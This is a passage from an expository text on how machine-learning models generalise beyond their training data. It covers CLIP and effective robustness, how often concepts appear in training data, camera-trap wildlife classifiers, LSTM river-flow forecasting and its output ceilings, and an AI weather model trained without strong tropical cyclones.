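A smaller experiment resembles the case of the network that told stars from moons by position. When Madan and colleagues removed the pooling step, which summarises features across the whole image, from their digit network, its accuracy at naming digits in unseen positions fell to baseline. In his thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Madan describes data diversity as a third driver of generalisation, alongside scale and architecture. In these experiments, the same varied images helped some architectures much more than others.

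### CLIP and effective robustness

Outside the laboratory, nobody can collect pictures of every object in every combination of conditions. Researchers usually train models on a very large collection of pictures from the web instead. The best-studied example is CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI introduced in 2021.

Before CLIP, most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. They did well on held-out ImageNet photographs but worse on new test sets of the same objects. Even on ImageNetV2, a test set collected by closely following the original procedure, most lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6.

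CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images from the web with their captions. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes an image's list more similar to the list for its own caption than to the lists for other captions. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish", one for each category, and picks the closest. This lets it classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on test sets with different kinds of images by up to 75%.

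A comparison of accuracy after the shift can be misleading, because classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the other test sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called effective robustness. It uses a collection of 204 models and fits a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary ones, which gives the accuracy to expect after the shift from a model's accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

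$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model that scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier with that score would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same categories. The CLIP model got 44.8%, so its effective robustness was about 31 points. It still did 24 points worse on drawings than on photographs, so a model with high effective robustness can still lose accuracy under the shift.

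Effective robustness can also be high for a bad model. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, loses no accuracy under a shift. A change should therefore count as an improvement only if it raises both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted test set.

### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, the loss function and the training distribution.

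The evidence on the number of images comes from earlier experiments with random subsets of a training set. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy, but the models stayed on the same curve, so their effective robustness did not change.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with ImageNet's labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. However, the best caption-trained model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on drawings, which is so low that any benefit from captions would be hard to see on drawings.

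A second experiment used almost 15 million Flickr images; CLIP does show effective robustness when trained on these. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This method used captions only to look up labels, yet its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. It had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

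Changing the test phrases sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect. Loss functions similar to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. The remaining possible explanation was the training distribution, and switching from ImageNet to the Flickr collection did improve robustness.

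The case against captions is not settled. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) takes the opposite view, and there is later evidence that rich captions help. Either way, captions help indirectly by letting developers train on hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

### Mixing sources from the web

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every distribution shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

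When Nguyen and colleagues combined training images from two sources, the model's effective robustness fell between the levels each source gave alone. They mixed 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection gathered by crawling the web, and compared the result with training on 15 million images from either source. Training on all 30 million images still gave an intermediate level. As they changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

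In the car experiments, where more variety helped, the extra combinations all varied the relation between model and angle, which the test also changed. A second web source may add variety that has little to do with drawings, so the two results need not conflict. Adding that source can also dilute effective robustness without lowering accuracy on drawings, because effective robustness subtracts the accuracy predicted from the ImageNet score. A model trained on all 30 million images could be more accurate on both photographs and drawings and still have intermediate effective robustness.

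### Whether CLIP had already seen the test

A web collection can also raise a model's test score by containing pictures very similar to the test images. LAION has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set has them for 0.04%. So drawings unlike those in an ImageNet classifier's training data may resemble pictures in CLIP's. Researchers who predict how drugs bind to proteins have the same difficulty when test proteins resemble training ones.

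Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper by removing the look-alikes. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on drawings, compared with 50.2% before the removal. The retrained model is the one in the worked example above, so it still had about 31 points of effective robustness. On four of the six test sets, removing the look-alikes changed accuracy by less than 1% of its value.

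They concluded that similar images could not explain most of CLIP's performance. But for a test drawing of a dog, their method deleted similar drawings of dogs from the training data and left drawings of many other things. A network could learn how drawings depict objects from the remaining drawings, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a drawing of a dog. They acknowledged this possibility and left it open.

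A year later, several of the same researchers found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier paper's most heavily filtered training set were still renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier to recognise photographs and renditions. They made it strict enough that 98% of the images it accepted were of the right kind, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, several of which contained many.

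They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

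CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contained none. Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings had therefore come from training on drawings.

The remaining 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing, so training on photographs does help a model recognise drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on shifted sets of photographs, such as ObjectNet. That benefit did not depend on drawings, though it may depend on unusual angles and backgrounds that remained among the 57 million photographs.

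The two experiments fit the results with cars. A network can often recognise a new pairing of an object and a style if it has trained on each separately, but it does much worse when the style is missing from its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger collections, because the relative loss on renditions was about the same with training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. This extrapolation is reasonable, but their CLIP models all had the same modest-sized design, and they tested only one kind of shift.

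### How often each object appears

Even when a collection covers the right styles, it may have very few pictures of a particular object. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with how well 34 models performed, ten of them CLIP models and the rest models that generate images from text. For CLIP, they counted an image only if the concept appeared in both the picture and its caption.

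Performance rose with the logarithm of the count, roughly as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of training images that show the concept. Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds the same number of points, $b$. With invented numbers, if a model recognises 40% of the objects it has seen 100 times and 50% of those it has seen 1,000 times, it takes 10,000 images to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%.

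Models do better on concepts that are more common in their training data, and training images that resemble the test images do not explain this trend. When Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images and repeated their analysis, accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the collections, and the same ones tended to be rare in all of them. If the formula holds, a web crawl ten times as large would multiply every count by about ten and raise accuracy on each concept by the same $b$ points, so accuracy on the rare ones would still be lower. For an object with 100 pictures, adding 900 pictures of that object alone would raise its accuracy by the same amount. This assumes that low counts cause low accuracy. Rare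 objects may also be harder to recognise (a worm snake, for example, is easy to confuse with other small snakes), and a comparison between concepts can't fully separate the two explanations.

Udandarao and colleagues assembled 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog, worm snakes and tropical kingbirds. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet. Among the largest models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for larger models.

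### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists face these problems when they use networks to identify animals in photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves. Each camera stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures share a background. If deer are common at one camera and foxes at another, a network can use the background as a shortcut to identify the animal, as networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

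*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, cites a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies in the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on images from its training distribution, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. The original paper, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, says researchers think the background causes such failures, because most models evaluate the whole image. The training set included images from 18 studies partly to address this problem, but that variety evidently did not solve it.

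O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that no test set can cover all the distances, angles, backgrounds and other species that a camera may record. They want researchers to publish their test images and state where they expect a model to work. They also recommend online tools that let ecologists try a model on their own labelled pictures before relying on it. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray adds that a model can seem very confident even when it is failing, so users may not notice the failure.

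The article's advice to test locally is sound, but its evidence does not show how large the loss usually is. The 36% figure is the worst result from a study published in 2020, and the article presents selected examples rather than new experiments. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of camera-trap AI, describes the evidence as conflicting. Some studies found steep losses at new locations, while others found that classifiers trained on many varied sites still performed acceptably there.

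The difficulty arises partly because sites differ in several ways. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, lists vegetation, infrared lighting, camera placement, the animals' posture and the mix of species. It also describes how a classifier may assign an animal missing from its list of labels to the most similar species on the list, unless it has an "unknown" option. More varied pictures of the known species cannot fix this failure, which matters most in surveys to find out which species live in an area.

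Local training data can make a large difference. *DeepFaune New England* adapts a model for European wildlife to the north-eastern United States and neighbouring areas. The adapted model identifies 24 kinds of animal with 97% accuracy. This is evidence that a retrained network can reuse much of what it learned from another continent, but not that the European model would have worked in North America unchanged.

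Mistakes on individual pictures also matter less for some purposes than for others. Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) describes a study by Washington State University and Google that used camera-trap images from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. The researchers fitted ecological models to species labels from a fully automated system and to labels from human experts. The results closely matched for most species, and the automated system took days instead of months. An ecological model combines many pictures, so some wrong labels can have little effect on its results if they are not concentrated at particular sites. Errors are a greater risk for rare species, where a few false sightings could outnumber the real ones.

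## River-flow forecasts trained on one catchment or on hundreds

Ecologists can improve a neural network for camera-trap pictures by retraining it on local ones. Most river-forecasting researchers have gone further and trained each network on only one river, which usually makes its forecasts worse than training it on many.

A catchment is the area of land that drains to a particular point on a river. Hydrologists who forecast the flow at that point usually have daily records of the catchment's weather and the river's flow. They often give the flow as a depth. A flow of 10 mm a day means the river carried away enough water in a day to cover the whole catchment 10 mm deep. Using depth lets hydrologists compare large rivers with small ones, and compare flow directly with rainfall.

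A storm can cause a flood or hardly raise the river, depending on whether it brings rain or snow and how wet the soil already is. Traditional models therefore track the water in several stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, using equations for how fast each one fills and drains. Hydrologists adjust the constants in these equations until the model reproduces the river's past flow. This has usually worked best when done for one catchment at a time.

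### A network with a memory

The most common neural network for this task is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes the weather one day at a time, typically for a whole year, and carries a list of numbers from each day to the next as its memory. Each number belongs to one memory cell, and on day $t$ the network updates it by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the cell's value from the day before, and $g_t$ is a new value between −1 and 1, which the network computes from the day's weather and its own previous output. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the same information. If $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the cell keeps its old value. If $f_t$ is 0 and $i_t$ is 1, the new value replaces it. The network then turns the cell's value into a hidden value,

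$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where $o_t$ is another gate between 0 and 1, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of the hidden values, plus a constant.

A cell can come to behave like a store of snow or groundwater if that reduces the training error. However, the design does not enforce conservation of water, so the network can forecast more or less water than the weather could supply.

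### One network for 531 rivers

In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) compared one LSTM trained on 531 catchments in the United States with separate LSTMs trained on each catchment. They repeated everything ten times with different random starting weights. The training data came from 1999 to 2008 and the test data from 1989 to 1999. Both kinds of network were tested only on rivers they had been trained on.

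Their main measure of accuracy was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{predicted}_t)^2}{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{average observed})^2}$$

A perfect forecast has an NSE of 1, and one that always predicts the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. Suppose a river flows at 2 mm a day all year, except for one flood of 60 mm. A model that gets every ordinary day exactly right but predicts only 30 mm for the flood has an NSE of 0.73. That is just below 0.75, the threshold for a "very good" model in one widely used guideline.

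A model with a high score can have other faults too. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model that lost 15% of its water, and its NSE was still 0.93.

The LSTM trained on all the catchments together was more accurate overall than the LSTMs trained on one catchment each. But two traditional models, which other research groups had fitted to 489 of the same catchments, worked better when fitted to each catchment separately. This is probably because a traditional model already contains equations for how rivers behave in general and needs data only to set its local constants, whereas an LSTM must also learn the general behaviour from data.

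One river's record is too small to cover every combination of conditions that might affect its flow. Li and colleagues illustrate this with six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, each divided into ten levels. This gives a million combinations, and 40 years of daily data can include at most 1.5% of them. Many of the combinations may never occur in nature, but a flood can easily involve one that is missing from the river's record.

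Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, compared networks on a worldwide sample of 159 catchments. Networks trained on a single catchment had a median NSE of 0.541, compared with 0.583 for a network trained on 6,375 catchments. Training that network further on each local record raised the median to 0.625. Local data are therefore still useful after broad training, although the extra training made forecasts worse in 14% of the catchments.

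Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that trained LSTMs to predict river flow, and found that 122 had trained them on individual catchments. Many such papers propose an improvement and test it against the single-catchment network. This is a weak baseline, so beating it is poor evidence that the improvement would help a properly trained network.

### Similar rivers or different ones

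The joint network had far more training data than the separate ones, and the data were more varied. To study these two effects, Kratzert and colleagues divided the 531 catchments into groups and trained a network on each. With random groups, accuracy kept rising with group size, up to the full 531. Networks trained on groups of similar catchments, chosen either by region or by 25 characteristics such as climate, soil and vegetation, did better than those trained on random groups of about the same size, but not as well as the network trained on all 531.

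For a fixed number of catchments, similar ones were more useful than varied ones. A wider range of angles helped in the experiment with cars, but those networks had to recognise unfamiliar combinations of car and angle, while the river-flow networks had to forecast the same rivers they had trained on. Variety may matter more for a river with no flow record, which the grouping experiment did not test.

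Adding very different rivers to the training data still improved forecasts on average, whereas adding X-rays from a second hospital often made predictions worse. A network that recognises the hospital is using a shortcut, because the scanner does not affect whether a patient has pneumonia. Recognising the catchment is useful because the same rain produces different flows on clay and on sand, and the network will forecast for the same catchments later.

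In some catchments, a network trained on a smaller group did better than the joint network, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which catchments these would be.

### Why an LSTM has a highest possible forecast

Broad training matters particularly for floods because an LSTM of this design can't forecast a flow above a certain level, whatever the weather. Suppose it has $n$ cells. Its forecast is

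$$\hat y_t = b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k h_{k,t}$$

where $h_{k,t}$ is the hidden value of cell $k$ on day $t$, and the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ stay fixed after training. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, since it is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1. A term with a positive weight is therefore largest when its hidden value is near 1, and a term with a negative weight is largest when its hidden value is near −1. In both cases the term approaches the absolute value of the weight. The forecast can never exceed

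$$b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} |w_k|$$

A network with three cells, weights of 6, −4 and 2, and a constant of 3, all in millimetres a day, has a ceiling of 3 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 15 mm a day. If heavy rain produces hidden values of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.5, the forecast is 3 + 5.4 + 2 + 1 = 11.4 mm a day. A much larger storm might bring the hidden values close to 1, −1 and 1, but the forecast would still be below 15 mm a day, even if the river rose to 40 mm a day.

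Only training can raise the ceiling, and it is unlikely to do so unless the data contain large flows. If a river never exceeded 12 mm a day during training, a ceiling of 15 mm does not increase the training error. In a joint training set, floods on wetter rivers push the weights up, which raises the ceiling for the drier rivers too. An LSTM's forecast levels off, unlike the network's curve in the failure on $x^2$, which continued past the data in a straight line.

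Kratzert and colleagues computed the ceilings of all their networks. Over the ten-year test period, river flows exceeded the ceilings of their own single-catchment networks more than 6,000 times, or about 12 days per catchment on average, but exceeded the joint network's ceiling only 10 times. A network can still badly underpredict flows below its ceiling, and the joint network also missed some floods.

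The data may not explain all of the difference. The joint network had 256 cells, while the single-catchment networks had 8, 16 or 32, and the ceiling is a sum with one term per cell.

### Artificial storms over Switzerland

Even a joint network can have a low ceiling. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs with 64 cells each on 196 Swiss catchments. The networks did very well on the test years, with a median NSE of 0.84. But their average ceiling was 73 mm a day, even though the training data included a flow of 183 mm a day from a flood in August 2005.

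River flows in the training data exceeded 73 mm on 66 days, so the networks could not reproduce floods they had trained on, which is a different problem from extrapolation. Those days made up only about 0.01% of the training data, so the networks may have reduced their average error more by fitting ordinary flows well. Measurement errors could also have contributed. Baste and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

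They then tested the networks with artificial storms. Switzerland's weather service publishes estimates of the rainfall expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years at each weather station. The researchers found 201 very wet days in the test period, across 25 catchments with a station in or near them, and replaced the actual rain with these estimates. The highest flow forecast was 60 mm a day, for a storm that dropped 304 mm in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days in a row did not raise the forecast above 60 mm.

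In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTMs forecast only 6% more flow. In the forecasts, a smaller share of the rain therefore reached the river in the heavier storm. Hydrologists generally expect this share to rise or stay the same, because wet soil can't absorb much more water. The experiment is evidence that the LSTMs' response is implausible, but it can't measure the forecast error, because nobody has measured how these rivers respond to such storms and the researchers changed the rainfall without changing the temperature or sunshine to match.

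The output ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts stopped at 60 mm and the ceiling was 73 mm. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the absolute value of its tanh was at least 0.9, at which point more rain could hardly change it. In the one-day storms, only about 40% to 75% of the cells were saturated, and heavier rain barely changed that percentage.

The gates explain much of the rest. In the update equation, each day's new contribution $i_t g_t$ is less than 1 in size however hard it rains, so a cell that starts the day at zero ends it with a tanh of at most 0.76. The researchers found that either the input gate kept most of the one-day storms out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held. Three-day storms saturated many more cells because the contributions had time to add up.

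### What more data and a larger network repaired

Baste and colleagues also trained a network with 256 cells on the Swiss data, and another of the same size on the Swiss data combined with the 531 US catchments. All figures are in millimetres a day:

| Training catchments | Cells | Ceiling | Highest forecast in the artificial storms | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 64 | 73 | 60 | 183 |
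| Swiss | 256 | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| Swiss and US | 256 | 194 | 110 | 299 |

A larger network raised the ceiling considerably without any new data, which supports the suspicion that network size explains part of the difference between the joint and single-catchment networks in the US. Adding the US catchments raised the ceiling again and increased the highest forecast by more than the larger network had. But the highest forecast was still far below the largest flow in the training data, and the share of rain reaching the river still fell in the heaviest one-day storms. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the network trained on both countries used fewer weather measurements and the first row is an average over five networks.

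When the researchers changed the training objective to give extra weight to the largest errors, the ceiling of the 64-cell networks rose to about 101 mm, but the highest forecasts did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. They also tried a newer kind of LSTM with gates that can exceed 1, which needs other steps to keep its values stable. Its ceiling was even lower, at about 66 mm.

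Forecasters often train several LSTMs with different random starting weights and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) tested this measure with ten LSTMs on 269 catchments in western Canada. The errors varied about twice as much as the disagreement implied at ordinary flows, and about 18 times as much at flows higher than any in the catchment's training record. Disagreement between runs can reveal underspecification but misses any error that all the runs share. Part of the gap may also come from the flow records, since measurements of extreme floods are less certain.

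### Adding physical equations

A hybrid model combines an LSTM with a traditional model. The LSTM processes the weather as before, but it produces constants for the traditional model instead of a flow. The traditional model then calculates the flow from its stores of water. In the hybrid that Baste and colleagues used for comparison, one LSTM sets 210 constants, which control 16 copies of a Swedish model called HBV and the delay before their water reaches the river. Water that enters a store has to stay there, evaporate or flow out, so the forecast has no fixed ceiling. In the three catchments where the LSTMs' forecasts rose by 6%, the hybrid's rose by 51%.

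Researchers disagree about whether adding physics to a neural network improves its river-flow forecasts. Kratzert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every attempt to add physics to a properly trained LSTM had made it less accurate.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated a harder test from a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, with small changes, on the same 531 US catchments. They trained the models only on years in which a river stayed below its five-year flood, the level it reaches on average once in five years, and tested them on years with larger floods. The median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. On floods rarer than once in 25 years, the LSTM and the hybrid differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. For the rarest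 floods, all three models typically missed the peak by close to 60%.

The models failed for different reasons. The LSTM had a ceiling of 83.9 mm a day and never forecast more than 78.9 mm. The hybrid produced higher peaks, but its version of HBV could not represent intense rain running quickly off the surface. In two of the largest floods, both in Oregon, more water flowed down the river than the recorded rainfall had supplied. Either the rainfall figures were too low or melting snow added water that the model did not account for. When rainfall is under-recorded, a model that conserves water will underpredict the flood, while an LSTM can learn to compensate if the error is consistent.

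*Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (Song, Sawadekar and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for a newer hybrid on the same US collection. The hybrid outperformed the LSTM on floods at or above the five-year level and had lower peak errors on 80% of floods that occur once in 50 years or less often. Its accuracy depended strongly on the training objective, and it improved on extreme floods when more of its parameters could vary daily. The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different hybrids.

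Several of the same researchers added the missing route for rapid runoff in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026), which compared an hourly hybrid with published LSTM forecasts. Overall accuracy was similar, with a median NSE of 0.710 for the hybrid and 0.726 for the better of two LSTMs. For floods expected less than once a century, that LSTM's error in the peak was typically 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third smaller.

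The equations may not be the only reason for this, because the two models also used different weather data, and the hybrid divided each catchment into many small areas while the LSTM treated it as a single unit. Comparing two versions of the hybrid is more informative. Removing the equations for rapid runoff hardly changed the median NSE (0.706), but it increased the errors at flood peaks. The choice of equations evidently matters, though an average score can miss its effect.

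Traditional models are also still improving. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) presents a process-based model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents.

Physical equations do not guarantee physically sensible forecasts either. Li and colleagues built 37 tests of whether models obey physical laws, such as whether flow falls when the air warms and rainfall stays the same. Traditional models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. Six of the seven AI-based models were hybrids or networks designed to conserve water, so the 74% is weak evidence about ordinary LSTMs. The one ordinary LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it.

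## A weather network trained without strong cyclones

A river model needs a weather forecast to warn of a flood several days ahead. For decades these forecasts came from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air, heat and water move through it. Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat physics-based models on most overall scores, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies.

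Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF ran a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly adjusted it to fit observations, so ERA5 has values even for places where nobody took measurements. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI weather models therefore still depend on physics-based ones for training data, and usually for the starting conditions of each forecast.

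FourCastNet, one of the first of these networks, takes 20 variables, such as wind, temperature and pressure, at points a quarter of a degree apart around the globe, and predicts their values six hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

### Removing the strong storms

The lower the pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon), the stronger the storm. Forecasters rate these storms from Category 1 to Category 5. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can learn from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 ones. A "gray swan" here is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

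The researchers trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. To exclude Category 3 to 5 storms, they deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013). Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so this removed a quarter of the data.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
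|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | Every snapshot with a Category 3 to 5 storm | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | About half of those snapshots | Better than with no strong cyclones, worse than with full data |
| None in the North Atlantic | About a tenth of those snapshots | Better than with no strong cyclones, worse than with full data |

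The last two rows refer to storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones were missing from training.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version of the data, each from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defining Category 5 as pressure in ERA5 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

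One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very quickly in September 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast made without strong cyclones in the training data had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In a later article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give Lee's pressure in ERA5 as 960 hPa.

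The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the network without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

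Removing training data at random did little harm, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. But even the networks trained on the full data forecast storms that were somewhat too weak, so leaving strong storms out of training is not the only cause of this error.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from ignoring a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

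$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $V$ is the speed of the wind around the centre, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the inward acceleration that keeps the air circling, with a correction for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. Since the network with full data forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without the balance, enforcing it might not rescue the other network.

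All of this evidence comes from one 2022 design, FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but the team did not test this. Training one FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models need much more computation.

### Why global accuracy hid the failure

The network trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the one trained on the full data, both on the usual measures averaged over the globe or the tropics and on Category 1 and 2 storms. A developer who looked only at those scores would not have known that this network would miss a Category 5 storm.

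The reason is rarity, as with the photographs of cows on beaches. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, according to a figure that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* Category 5 storms cover much less.

Both networks predicted the storms' tracks about equally well, so comparing the tracks did not reveal the problem either. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, and these winds are not rare.

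### Storms from another ocean

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often have them. These did not help the network, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and very low pressure almost always comes with violent wind near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes grow from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their pressure can be just as low while the wind is light. The training data therefore needed storms in which the variables were related as they are in strong tropical cyclones, as well as coverage of each variable's range.

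Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, correctly predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of their forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the network forecast about as well as the one trained on the full data. The North Atlantic case closely parallels the cars seen from new angles, because the network had trained on strong cyclones and on Atlantic weather, but never on strong Atlantic cyclones.

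Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks performed worse than the full-data one because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Pacific, which supplied about half of the removed snapshots, but less convincing for the Atlantic, which supplied only about 9%. Some of what a network learns about strong storms may therefore be specific to one ocean.

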